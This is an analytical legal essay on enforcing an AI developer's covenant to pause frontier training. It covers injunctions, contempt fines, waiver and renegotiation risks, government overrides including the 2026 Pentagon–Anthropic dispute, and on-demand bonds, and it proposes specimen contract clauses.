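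Elon Musk tried to withdraw from his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter sued for specific performance, an order requiring him to complete the purchase, and the court scheduled a trial for October. Musk gave in before the trial began and completed the purchase that month at the original price (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict*, 2026). The court never ruled, so the case is evidence that a credible threat of an order can lead a party to honor a contract.

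*Candor Compass LLC v. Identivisuals SRL* is a much smaller case but more relevant to AI contracts. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026) ordered a startup to hand over its emotion-detection technology. The startup had signed a brief term sheet with a company that wanted to sell the technology to lawyers. It had promised to deliver everything needed to use the technology independently, put the rest in escrow, and transfer ownership if it broke the agreement. The startup did not tell the buyer that it had stopped paying the developers who controlled the product, and it then delivered almost nothing and put nothing in escrow.

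The startup argued that the terms were too vague because they did not define "materials" or "IP". Zurn held that the terms were specific enough because they described what the materials had to enable the buyer to do. A limit of 10^26 operations is far more precise than that description.

She also explained that when a contract specifies its own remedy, Delaware law requires the party resisting that remedy to give a persuasive, case-specific reason not to enforce it. The court still has discretion, and the claimant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the contract is valid, that the claimant is ready to perform its own side, and that fairness favours the order. Hardship is a weak defence if the defendant caused it or could clearly foresee it. A would struggle to argue that the hardship of a pause was unforeseeable, because it negotiated a covenant about pausing.

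The startup proposed that the buyer keep a licence instead of taking ownership. Zurn refused, partly because that would have required the court to keep enforcing the startup's delivery and escrow duties. Transferring ownership and completing a merger are one-time acts, whereas a pause lasts for months. These cases therefore support B's right to an order more than they show that a judge will want to supervise compliance with it.

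### What Musk v. OpenAI decided

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest a court has come to ruling on whether a frontier developer must keep its founding promises. Musk, a co-founder, gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He says he did so on the conditions that it would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She called it "debatable" whether Elon Musk's emails and social media posts amounted to a contract or a charitable trust, according to Firstpost. Courthouse News reports that she found no contract or gift document setting out terms, but rejected OpenAI's claim that there was no evidence of specific commitments. At an earlier hearing she had asked why anyone would give so much money "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

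Musk's standing, meaning his right to bring the claim, also depended on whether a trust existed (Fortune (2025)). In January 2026 the judge let the trust claim go to trial. She found the evidence unclear and held that Musk had not lost standing by donating through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so the trial did not settle whether the promises were binding or whether OpenAI had broken them. Musk said he would appeal. But according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), which follows the case into August, he had not yet filed a notice of appeal, and the judge had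 not entered the separate judgment he wanted so that he could appeal immediately.

B would start from a much stronger position, with a signed contract that names it as the enforcing party, but it could still lose by waiting too long. The judge agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit company causes "significant and irreparable harm", according to Local News Matters. A trustee like B could cite this to argue that harm to the public counts even if the trustee itself has lost nothing.

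### Six months against a court's timetable

| Stage | Example | Time from request | Share of a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Emergency request | A few days | About 2% |
| Ruling on a preliminary injunction | *Musk v. OpenAI* | About three months | 50% |
| Ruling after a fast trial | *IBP v. Tyson* | 11 weeks | 42% |
| Date set for a fast trial | *Twitter v. Musk* | 14 weeks | 53% |
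| Ruling after an ordinary trial | *Candor Compass* | At least 20 months | More than three whole pauses |

Suppose A starts a forbidden run on day 0, and an evaluator discovers it on day 30. B gives notice, A has 48 hours to cure the breach, and B goes to court on day 32. If the judge grants a temporary order three days later, A will have trained for 35 days. If the judge refuses and schedules a trial as quickly as in the Twitter case, A will have trained for 129 days by the time the trial begins.

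A temporary restraining order preserves the status quo until the court can hear both sides. If a federal judge issues one without hearing A, it lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if A agrees. B then needs a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial. B should not wait for the named expert to decide whether the run is covered, since that could take another 14 days.

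B is most likely to fail at the preliminary stage. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court required claimants to show that they would probably win and that irreparable harm was likely, not merely possible. Musk failed because the existence of a trust was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The first step of the usual English test, as set out by Judiciary NI, requires only a serious issue to be tried, and a toss-up would presumably qualify.

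B could have very strong evidence of a breach, because it would have a written trigger report and computing records. Proving likely harm is harder, because a forbidden run that raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.14 percentage points does not make catastrophe likely. As under the penalty rule, B would have to argue that the added risk is itself the harm, and a judge might not accept that.

Federal courts also normally require a claimant to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a pause costs A $20 billion over six months, 14 days would cost about $1.5 billion. Few trustees could post that much, though the federal government is exempt from posting security. The covenant should set a low limit on the security. A judge does not have to accept the limit, but A would find it awkward to ask for more.

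### Contempt of court

A developer that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court. A judge can impose daily fines or jail a responsible executive until the company complies. The court can also punish past violations in a separate criminal proceeding.

Fines for contempt can grow quickly. In 1988 a federal judge fined the city of Yonkers, New York, $100 for the first day it refused to carry out a housing agreement, and the fine doubled every day after that. An appeals court capped it at $1 million a day, and the city gave in as the fines approached that level. Without a cap, the fine for the thirtieth day alone would have been about $54 billion. The penalty rule does not apply to these fines, and judges may take a company's wealth into account when setting them.

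In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court set aside $52 million in contempt fines because they punished widespread breaches of a complex order and the union had not had a jury trial. B should therefore ask for a short, simple order that a judge can enforce with fines that stop as soon as A complies.

Contempt proceedings can also take longer than a six-month pause would last. A court order requiring Apple to let app makers direct customers to other ways of paying took effect in January 2024. Apple then charged a new commission on those purchases. In April 2025 the judge, who also heard Musk's case, found that Apple had wilfully violated the order.

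A federal injunction also binds A's officers and employees, and anyone who knowingly helps A disobey it. B should send a copy to the companies that supply A with cloud computing, because they can shut down the machines and have no reason to risk being held in contempt of court to help A.

### Foreign affiliates, national security and supervision

A court can order A to control its subsidiaries, but it may have no power over a foreign affiliate's staff or computers. Many countries will enforce a foreign judgment for money but not a foreign injunction. In *26 Capital v. Tiger Resort Asia* (2023), a Delaware judge refused to force through a merger involving a casino in Manila. He objected to the buyer's bad behavior and was also concerned about supervising steps that people would have to take in the Philippines. B should require every affiliate that could train a large model to sign the covenant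 and accept the authority of a named court.

National security is a more serious obstacle. In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales. The Supreme Court lifted the disputed limits, giving great weight to senior officers' views about the training the Navy needed. If the Defense Department told a judge that it needed A's next model, B might well lose on the public interest. The Defense Production Act also lets the federal government require companies to put its orders first, and protects those companies from liability for breaking other contracts as a result.

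The covenant can reduce this risk by making an exception only for work that a written federal order requires. A should not be able to resume other work by citing a general statement that AI matters to national defence. The objection will be much harder for A to make if B is the federal government itself.

A judge who is reluctant to supervise research can leave most of the checking to the evaluator. The order could forbid A from exceeding a computing limit on listed machines and require the evaluator to report every week. The judge would then have to decide only whether A had exceeded it, unless A claimed that a run was exempt safety training. An additional clause would help with several of these problems:

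10. If A starts or continues a covered run during a pause:
    - (a) A accepts that money cannot repair the harm, and B may ask a court for an immediate order with security of no more than $1 million.
    - (b) Each day of the run adds a day to the pause.
    - (c) E gives the court weekly reports on A's computing records.
    - (d) A and every affiliate that has signed this covenant accept the authority of the Delaware courts.

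Without paragraph (b), a judge may find that the pause expired before the trial and that there is nothing left to order.

### When the stake can be smaller

Musk's agreement to buy Twitter included a $1 billion termination fee. When Twitter sued, its shares had fallen to about $33, below the agreed price of $54.20, so Musk would have saved roughly $17 billion at the market price by escaping the deal. The fee alone was far too small to hold him to it. Twitter could insist on completion because the contract also gave it a right to specific performance, subject to conditions about financing.

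A fast injunction would also reduce the stake A needs to post. Suppose breaking a six-month pause gains A $20 billion, spread evenly over the six months, and B has a 90 percent chance of discovering the run and collecting the stake. If B discovers the run, a court stops it on the day shown below. Otherwise, A keeps the whole gain.

| When the court stops the run | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| Never | About $22 billion |
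| Day 129, when a fast trial might begin | About $16 billion |
| Day 35, by temporary order | About $6 billion |

Poor monitoring makes the reduction smaller. With a gain of $100 billion and a 50 percent chance of discovery, stopping the run on day 35 lowers the required stake from $200 billion to only about $119 billion, because half of all forbidden runs would never reach a judge. The figures also assume that A obeys the order. If A could make its most valuable discovery in the first month, B would still need nearly the full stake.

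## Guarding against waiver and renegotiation

B can hold an adequate stake and a right to an injunction and still use neither. It can waive a breach by not acting on it, or agree with A to amend the covenant so that continued training is no longer a breach. A clause that forbids waiver and amendment does little to prevent either.

### Why a ban on amendment does not hold

The classic American case is *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919). A mining company had sent an employee to the Yukon to investigate claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and required any waiver of that term to be in a signed document. He invested in some related claims, and the company's president and general manager agreed orally. The company later tried to take his profits, arguing that only written consent counted. Judge Benjamin Cardozo disagreed, writing that "Those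 who make a contract, may unmake it" and that they can change a clause forbidding changes like any other. The employee kept $27,300 and a block of shares.

New York has since passed a statute that generally blocks oral changes if the contract requires changes to be in writing. Delaware, whose law B would probably choose, still follows Cardozo's approach. Its Supreme Court held in *Pepsi-Cola Bottling Co. v. Pepsico* (1972) that the parties to a written contract may amend it orally despite such a clause, although Delaware judges want clear proof. If one of B's managers tells A by phone to carry on for now, A may have a defence.

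English law is stricter about form. In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (Lord Sumption, 2018), a tenant owed more than £12,000 for serviced offices. The landlord's credit controller had agreed by telephone to let it pay later, but the contract required both sides to sign any variation. The UK Supreme Court held that the telephone agreement had no effect. Sumption saw no reason to stop businesses from agreeing to change a contract only in a particular form. A party that relied on an informal change might still have a defence, but it would need more than the informal promise itself.

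The English rule protects B from a careless telephone call, but it leaves the public exposed to a deliberate release from the covenant, because A and B can still sign a written amendment. Lord Briggs, who reached the same result in *Rock Advertising* on narrower grounds, observed that such a clause lasts as long as any one party insists on it. To be hard to undo, a covenant therefore needs at least one party that will want to keep it.

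### When A and B both want the pause to end

Suppose a pause would cost developer A $20 billion, and its stake is just large enough to make a breach unprofitable, so A intends to pause. If B, which would receive the stake after a breach, offers to release A from its promise for $5 billion, A saves $15 billion. B gets $5 billion instead of nothing, since A would otherwise have kept its promise and forfeited nothing. The public bears the extra risk and has no say in the deal.

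A larger stake does not help here, because it raises the cost of breaching the agreement but not of being released from it. If B gives in 40 percent of the time when A asks for a release, about 40 percent of pauses will end early regardless of the stake.

B could agree to release A from the pause for reasons other than greed. If a rival with no covenant overtakes A in the third month, A loses more by pausing, and B may sincerely believe that the pause protects the public less because someone else is building the dangerous models anyway. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its own pledge.

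### How often lenders renegotiate

*Renegotiation of Financial Contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) examines a large sample of private credit agreements between American listed companies and their lenders. The parties renegotiated more than 90 percent of the long-term agreements before they were due to end, often early, and made large changes to the amount, interest or length of the loan. The main causes were new information about the borrower's credit, collateral and investment opportunities, and changes in the credit and stock markets. The parties were rarely responding to a default or financial distress.

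A rival's breakthrough is also new information about A's opportunities, so investors would probably expect to renegotiate a pause covenant after such a breakthrough. But the lenders in this study were protecting their own money and could ask for something in return, such as a higher interest rate. Ordinary loans rarely contain terms that protect outsiders, so the study does not show that lenders would have given up such a term.

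Shareholders have even less reason than lenders to refuse a release. An investor with 5 percent of A gains $1 billion if continued training makes A worth $20 billion more, so the investor would release A without being paid to. Promising the investor part of the stake doesn't solve this, because if the investor refuses a release, A will keep the pause and the investor will get neither the $1 billion nor any of the stake. No investor should therefore be able to release A on its own.

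### Governments can excuse almost anything

A government agency can also decide not to enforce a developer's commitment to pause. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review such decisions, so a citizen would have great difficulty challenging one. Federal law gives the government several other ways to release a developer from its commitment.

**Changing the law.** During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy lenders to take over failing ones by agreeing to let the buyers count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill towards their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators then seized two of the three lenders that later sued. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress could change the rule, but that the government had to pay damages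 for breaking its contracts.

*Winstar* would help A if the government had promised not to penalise it for pausing and then penalised it anyway, but it would not help the public if the government released A from its commitment to pause, since A would have no complaint. Congress could probably pass a law cancelling the covenant even if a private trustee held it, because the Constitution's Contract Clause restricts state laws that impair contracts but does not apply to Congress.

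**Amending the contract for national defence.** Officials normally cannot give up the government's rights under a contract unless the government gets something in return. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise agencies with defence functions to give up such rights for nothing if they find that this would facilitate the national defence. The regulations give the example of a contractor whose losses threaten its ability to continue essential defence work, and A could easily claim that a long pause puts it in that position. The statute makes agencies notify Congress before committing large sums, but giving up a right commits no money, so Congress might not hear of it in advance.

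**Ordering A to continue.** Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company from "damages or penalties" for any act that results from complying with an order under that law, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Informal pressure may be enough. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an aircraft maker could be excused for late deliveries to an airline when the government had informally asked it to put military work first. The transfer of founders' units under the LLC agreement might survive such an order because it depends on a condition and is arguably neither damages nor a penalty, but no court has decided this.

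### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the federal government tried to make Anthropic remove safety limits from a contract. The limits concerned how the military could use Claude, not whether Anthropic could train new models, but the episode shows how hard a government can press a developer to change a contract's terms.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department (which the government now calls the Department of War) used the model and had no technical means of stopping it. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while the limits were in place, and in July 2025 awarded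 it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and in early March the department formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

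Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results conflict:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The second statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that word, whatever the motive.

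The second ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Claude government-wide, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed similar panel decisions before. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation remains in force.

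The government's position has some merit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that an army cannot plan properly if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it. A government that signed a pause covenant in peacetime might make the same argument for ending the pause in wartime.

Anthropic held out even though it estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026)). A paused developer would have much less reason to hold out, because the government would be offering it what it wanted. A court would not necessarily slow the government down either. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case, it weighed military needs in an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial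 harm to a single private company", quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The ruling on manipulation also creates a risk for covenants that require new safeguards. If A trains a model to refuse dangerous requests because its covenant requires it, the department could treat that as manipulation too. A covenant that only stops new training runs carries less of this risk, because it doesn't change models already in use.

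### Making a release harder

One of the best defences is to give outside beneficiaries a veto over changes to their rights under the covenant. This answers Cardozo because A and B's power to unmake their own bargain would not let them give away somebody else's rights. American law generally lets the parties agree that they cannot alter a named beneficiary's rights without its consent, and an English statute has a similar effect once the beneficiary has accepted those rights. The covenant could name two organisations that own no shares in A, such as a university and a consumer group, and have them accept in writing on the day of signing. Naming "the public" would be too vague, and courts are reluctant to let ordinary citizens enforce government contracts.

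Delaware's LLC statute provides the same protection for the founders' units. If an LLC agreement requires an outsider's approval for amendments, the members generally cannot amend it without that approval. The safety fund should have this veto and another over mergers, because the members could otherwise use a merger to replace the agreement.

**Several enforcing parties.** Loans from a group of lenders usually let a majority waive minor terms, but every affected lender must agree to reduce what the borrower owes. A pause covenant should likewise let any one party enforce but require all of them to release. Suppose that each party has a 40 percent chance of agreeing to a bad release and a 90 percent chance of agreeing to a justified one, and that they decide independently:

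| Who must agree | Chance of a bad release | Chance of a justified release |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 40% | 90% |
| Two out of three | 35% | 97% |
| All three | 6% | 73% |

Requiring a majority barely reduces bad releases. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates them, but it also blocks about a quarter of justified releases. The true chance of a bad release would be higher than 6 percent because the parties would not be fully independent, since a war or a rival's breakthrough would influence all of them. A party could also demand money for its consent, which the covenant should forbid.

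The trust deed should give an independent trustee no power to release A except on the stated exit terms. Any other release by the trustee would then be invalid, and A could not claim to have been misled, because it would have read the deed. A court could still modify the trust if circumstances changed a great deal, but only after hearing the case.

**Automatic payment instructions.** Many escrow agreements let the two main parties override all other terms by signing a joint instruction. The safety fund should be a party to the escrow so that A and B cannot do this without its consent. In the arrangement described earlier, the agent also waits for B to state that A did not cure the breach, so B could waive the stake by not sending the statement. The named expert, rather than B, should decide whether A cured the breach. The instructions must also use the definition of a covered run from the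 day of signing. Otherwise A and B could redefine the breach without changing the escrow, much as Intel's amended contract redefined completion.

**Public notice.** The contract could require A and B to publish any proposed amendment 60 days before it takes effect. Listed companies already have to report important changes to major contracts, but usually only after signing them. Advance notice would give journalists, legislators and the named beneficiaries time to object, but it wouldn't by itself block an amendment, so Microsoft and OpenAI could still have dropped their AGI clause under such a rule.

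**Reciprocal contracts.** If A and its rivals have all promised to pause, A should need the rivals' consent to be released from its promise. They will refuse if only A wants to resume, because they would fall behind, but reciprocity is a weak defence if they all want to resume.

An act of Congress or a valid order under the Defense Production Act can override any of these private arrangements, but the arrangements can force the government to act openly and in writing.

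### The case for letting the parties change their minds

People who want flexibility have a serious argument. Nobody can foresee five years of AI development, and a pause that made sense at signing may later do harm. The test might have a defect that a retest does not reveal. Or A might need to train a model to defend hospitals or power stations against attacks by someone else's AI.

The hardest case is one in which a less careful rival could take the lead. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2 percent if developer A leads without pausing, 1 percent if A leads after a pause, and 5 percent if the rival leads. If A doesn't pause, the rival has a 30 percent chance of leading, and the overall risk is 2.9 percent. If a pause raises the rival's chance to 50 percent, the overall risk rises slightly, to 3.0 percent. If it raises the rival's chance only to 40 percent, the overall risk falls to 2.6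 percent. The decision therefore depends on how much a pause would help the rival, which A has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

A pause that nobody can end may never take effect, because a cautious board will not sign a covenant that could ruin the company by mistake. Courts are also more willing to enforce a restraint that can be adjusted as circumstances change.

A promise also has to hold when A would rather break it, because nobody needs a promise to make A do what it already wants to do. If A can leave whenever a rival seems threatening, its rivals have no reason to trust the pause and will keep racing, which gives A its excuse to leave. The covenant can still have exits, but they should be narrow, and someone other than A and B has to confirm the facts.

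### Proposed exit terms

The specimen covenant could include the following clause:

11. Nobody may shorten a pause or excuse a breach except under this clause.
    - (a) If E and F both find that the test behind a trigger report was invalid, and publish their reasons, the pause ends.
    - (b) If E finds that a developer outside this covenant has released a model that meets the standard in clause 3 without the safeguards in the schedule, A may resume covered runs up to the amount of computing that E estimates the model used. This excludes any model built with A's technology or money.
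    - (c) If a written federal order requires a particular run, A may carry out only that run. The pause grows by as many days as the run takes.
    - (d) Any other change that loosens the covenant, including a change to this clause, requires the signatures of A, B and both named beneficiaries after 60 days' public notice. It cannot take effect during a pause.
    - (e) Nobody may accept anything of value for agreeing to a change. The stake stays in place after any exit.

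Paragraph (d) prevents the covenant from being loosened when the temptation to loosen it is greatest. The burden is limited because each pause lasts six months. A and B can still tighten the covenant by themselves at any time.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| In month two, E finds that the simulated network had an obvious flaw | The pause ends if F agrees |
| A rival announces a powerful model but does not release it | The pause continues |
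| A rival releases a larger model that passes the test and has no safeguards | A may train up to the same size |
| A gives its model to a small company, which releases it | The pause continues |
| A general telephones A and asks it to resume | The pause continues |
| The government orders a specific run in writing | A carries out that run only |
| A offers B $5 billion for a release | The pause continues |
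| A and B agree that the covenant is out of date | They can change it after the pause, if both beneficiaries agree |

Paragraph (b) is much narrower than the exception in the second version of Anthropic's policy, which also applied if a rival was about to pass a threshold. But if a rival overtook A through better methods while using less computing, the paragraph would not let A catch up. E might also misjudge how much computing the rival used, since developers often keep that figure secret.

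A rival that trains a dangerous model in secret is a more serious problem, because E cannot test a model it has never seen. Clause 11 would then keep A paused when resuming might be safer. B could add an exit based on government intelligence, but outsiders could not check the claim, and it would come from officials who wanted A to resume. It would be better to leave that exit out and accept the risk for six months, unless the government is willing to issue a written order and take responsibility for it.

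## Declaring a breach and collecting the stake

Clause 11 stops B from releasing A, but B still has to turn a forbidden run into a payment, and a missed step can give A or a surety a defence. If someone finds the run while it is still going, the specimen's time limits lead to this sequence:

1. Evidence. E copies A's computing records before anyone accuses A, because A controls the originals.
2. Notice, on day 0. B writes to A, identifying the run and the clause, and sends copies to the named expert, the safety fund and anyone who has issued a bond.
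3. Cure, until day 2. This is the 48 hours that clause 7 allows.
4. Declaration, by day 16. The expert certifies that the run was covered, that A did not cure it, and how many days it has lasted so far. B then declares a breach.
5. Demand, on day 16. B sends the certificate and a signed demand to whoever holds the money.
6. Payment, by day 23. This allows five business days for checking the documents, the limit that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) sets in its rules for demand guarantees.
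7. Challenge. A asks a court to stop the payment or, later, to order its return.
8. Recovery. The fund keeps what A owed and gives back anything it should not have received.

### Paying on documents or on proof

An on-demand bond, which the ICC calls a demand guarantee, obliges the issuer to pay when it receives stated documents, without proof that A broke the covenant. A conditional bond pays only if B proves the breach, and normally no more than A itself owes. Letters of credit are payable on demand, while most American surety bonds are conditional. The drafter has to choose one type. ICC's *A commentary on URDG 758* warns against promising to pay "on first written demand" and then asking for evidence of default, because a court must then work out which type the parties meant.

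The American Institute of Architects' A312 bond, a standard form in private construction, shows how slow a conditional bond can be. *Bruner & O'Connor on Construction Law* sets out the steps in the bond's 1984 version. The owner must warn the contractor and the surety, try to arrange a meeting, and wait at least 20 days after the warning before declaring a default. The owner must also end the contractor's right to finish the job and agree to hand over the unpaid part of the price. The surety can then let the contractor finish, finish the job itself, find a replacement, pay, or deny liability. If the surety does nothing, the owner has to send another notice and wait 15 days. At least 35 days therefore pass before the surety is in default, and the owner may still have to sue.

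Some of these terms make no sense for a pause. A surety can't pause on A's behalf, and if B had to terminate A's contract before claiming, the termination would free A from the pause. B would need a specially written bond, which sureties tend to resist. New York City, Philadelphia and the National Association of Attorneys General each proposed bonds that removed the surety's usual defences. According to Bruner and O'Connor, all three materially changed or withdrew their proposals after negotiating with the surety industry.

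### A surety's defences

Many owners have lost valid claims on conditional bonds because they got the procedure wrong. In 2004 a federal appeals court released a surety because a town had taken over the work without first giving the surety 15 days' notice. An Indiana court held in 2011 that an owner who gives late notice must show that the delay did not harm the surety. A New York court released another surety after two change orders, made without the surety's consent, nearly doubled the contract price. A and B should therefore get the surety's written agreement before they tighten the computing limit partway through the covenant.

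The bond's wording can also leave some breaches uncovered. In a 1913 case from Puerto Rico, a contractor missed its targets for the first and second years, but the surety avoided paying because the bond covered only completion of the whole job within three years. A pause bond should therefore refer to each forbidden run, not to whether A has performed the covenant over five years.

Waiting too long can defeat a claim even if no deadline has passed. The US government took more than eight years to demand payment on a $50,000 bond for duties on Chinese garlic, by which time the importer had disappeared. Vaden (2024), in *United States of America v. Aegis Security Insurance Company*, held that the government had to make its demand within a reasonable time, although the six-year limit for suing began only when it sent the bill. The government blamed the delay on one agency's failure to tell another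 that the duties were due. Insurance Business' *Aegis beats US in court as judge tosses $100k bond claim* reports that a similar claim later failed after a delay of nearly eight years. A surety might likewise blame B for E's delay in reporting evidence, so the covenant should give E a deadline for reporting a suspected run.

### The refinery case and the fraud exception

An English case shows how hard it is to stop payment on an on-demand bond. BapCo, which owns an oil refinery in Bahrain, had hired a consortium to upgrade it for $4.2 billion. In May 2025 an explosion at the refinery killed three workers. The consortium blamed BapCo and asked for more time, but BapCo refused and claimed $484 million for delay, the most the contract allowed. On Thursday 21 May 2026 BapCo demanded that sum from HSBC, which had issued the bond. The consortium went to the High Court in London the next day because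 it expected the bank to pay before the Eid holiday began on Monday.

The consortium lost and must pay all of BapCo's legal costs, according to Keating Chambers' *TTSJV v BapCo* (2026). Pepperall (2026), in *TTSJV W.L.L. & Ors v BapCo Refining B.S.C. (Closed)*, ruled that unless there is fraud, a contractor must clearly establish that the contract forbade the demand, and that a seriously arguable case is not enough. Burges Salmon's *Not so fast* gives examples of terms that could meet this test, such as a requirement for a certificate or a ban on demanding payment until a particular dispute is resolved. B can accept the certificate but should refuse the ban, because it would let A delay payment by starting a dispute.

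Two of the consortium's arguments would probably come up again in a dispute over a pause. The consortium said the delay damages were a penalty, because BapCo was already earning money from parts of the refinery. Pepperall thought this was potentially arguable at most, and said a judge could not settle it at a hurried hearing with evidence from only one side. The consortium also said it owed nothing until an arbitrator had decided whether it deserved more time. But the contract required both sides to respect BapCo's decision while they disputed it, much as the specimen covenant keeps the pause in force during a dispute.

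If an English court took the same approach to a pause bond, A would probably have to pay first and raise the penalty rule afterwards. This would considerably help B, although A could still win the money back.

Fraud is the main exception. Lord Denning's 1978 test, quoted in Fenwick Elliott's *TTSJV & Ors v BapCo Refining B.S.C*, requires a clear fraud that the bank knows about. New York's statute, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014), refers to "material fraud". It allows a judge to stop payment only if the objector will more likely than not prove the fraud and anyone the order might harm is adequately protected against loss. Forging the expert's certificate would be fraud by B, but honestly demanding payment for a run that turned out to be just under the computing limit would not.

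American judges may be quicker than English ones to grant a short delay. FindLaw reports that they often issue temporary orders when only the customer and the bank are in court. A contract cannot prevent this, because fraud and injunctions are matters for the law and the courts, according to the ICC commentary. If A and B choose arbitration instead, they should check whether the rules provide for urgent protective orders before the other side has been heard. The rules of the ICC and Singapore's arbitration centre now do, according to Pinsent Masons' *English court confirms high bar for resisting performance bond calls*.

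These rules protect a bank's promise to pay, but they don't protect money in escrow. To get that protection, B could have banks hold the $40 billion in clause 9 as security and issue letters of credit for that amount.

### A payment clause

The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) publishes a model on-demand clause for agricultural investments. Within a month of signing, the investor must deliver an unconditional and irrevocable bank guarantee. The other party can draw the full amount if the investor has not met its initial conditions by a deadline. The investor gets the guarantee back if it meets those conditions, or if it ends the agreement because of the other party's breach.

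The IISD clause does not require an outsider to confirm that the investor missed the deadline. That may be acceptable because a missed deadline is usually easy to check, but a forbidden training run is harder to verify. Some construction bonds require more. Wilken (2026), in *Keating Legal Update Spring 2026*, describes a Barclays bond that let the employer support its demand with what appeared to be a certified copy of a judgment, an arbitrator's award or a decision. According to Taylor Wessing's *Performance bonds and the high bar for interim injunctions* (2026), a judge refused to stop Barclays from paying about £2.5 million on that bond, although the contractor still disputed the underlying claim.

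If B's own statement were enough, the stake could be paid by day 9. Waiting for the expert's certificate takes another two weeks. The safety fund has nothing urgent to spend the money on, unlike an employer on a building site, who may need it quickly to hire another contractor. An injunction also does more than a payment to stop the run.

A wrongful demand could be very expensive, however. Suppose a false accusation cuts A's $1 trillion value by 5 percent. Its owners lose $50 billion, even if the fund later returns every dollar. If the certificate reduces the chance of a wrongful demand from 5 percent to 1 percent, it saves them $2 billion on average, so the two weeks are well worth it. The specimen covenant could therefore include this clause:

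12. The $40 billion in clause 9 is payable as follows:
    - (a) Banks acceptable to B hold the money as security and issue irrevocable letters of credit for it. These stay in force until two years after the covenant ends.
    - (b) Each bank pays within five business days of receiving the expert's certificate, a copy of the notice to cure and a signed demand. It may not ask for other evidence.
    - (c) If B makes no demand within seven days of the certificate, the safety fund may do so.
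    - (d) The fund spends no money and sells no units for one year. If a court finds that A did not owe them, the fund returns them with any income.
    - (e) Anyone who knowingly makes a false demand compensates A for its losses and can no longer enforce the covenant.

A should start any challenge immediately, because after a year the fund may have spent the money.

### Five breaches

The specimen's $200 billion stake now consists of $40 billion in letters of credit and units representing 15 percent of A. The table adjusts the earlier assumption that each step has an 80 percent chance of success. The new figures are illustrative, except that an open breach is certain to be found. The chance of payment rises to 90 percent in every case because the banks check only documents.

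| Case | Time from notice to first payment | Recovered | Found × proved × paid | Chance of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | Not specified | $200 billion | 80% × 80% × 80% | 51% |
| Honest dispute, but A keeps training | 23 days | $9 billion in cash, $153 billion in units | 100% × 90% × 90% | 81% |
| Secret run, found a year later | 23 days | $40 billion in cash, $165 billion in units | 50% × 80% × 90% | 36% |
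| Open run with informal government approval | 23 days | Up to $40 billion in cash, $165 billion in units | 100% × 60% × 90% | 54% |
| Run by an affiliate abroad | 30 days | $20 billion in cash, $157 billion in units | 60% × 70% × 90% | 38% |
| Insolvency before payment | 23 days | $40 billion in cash, almost nothing in units | 80% × 80% × 90% | 58% |

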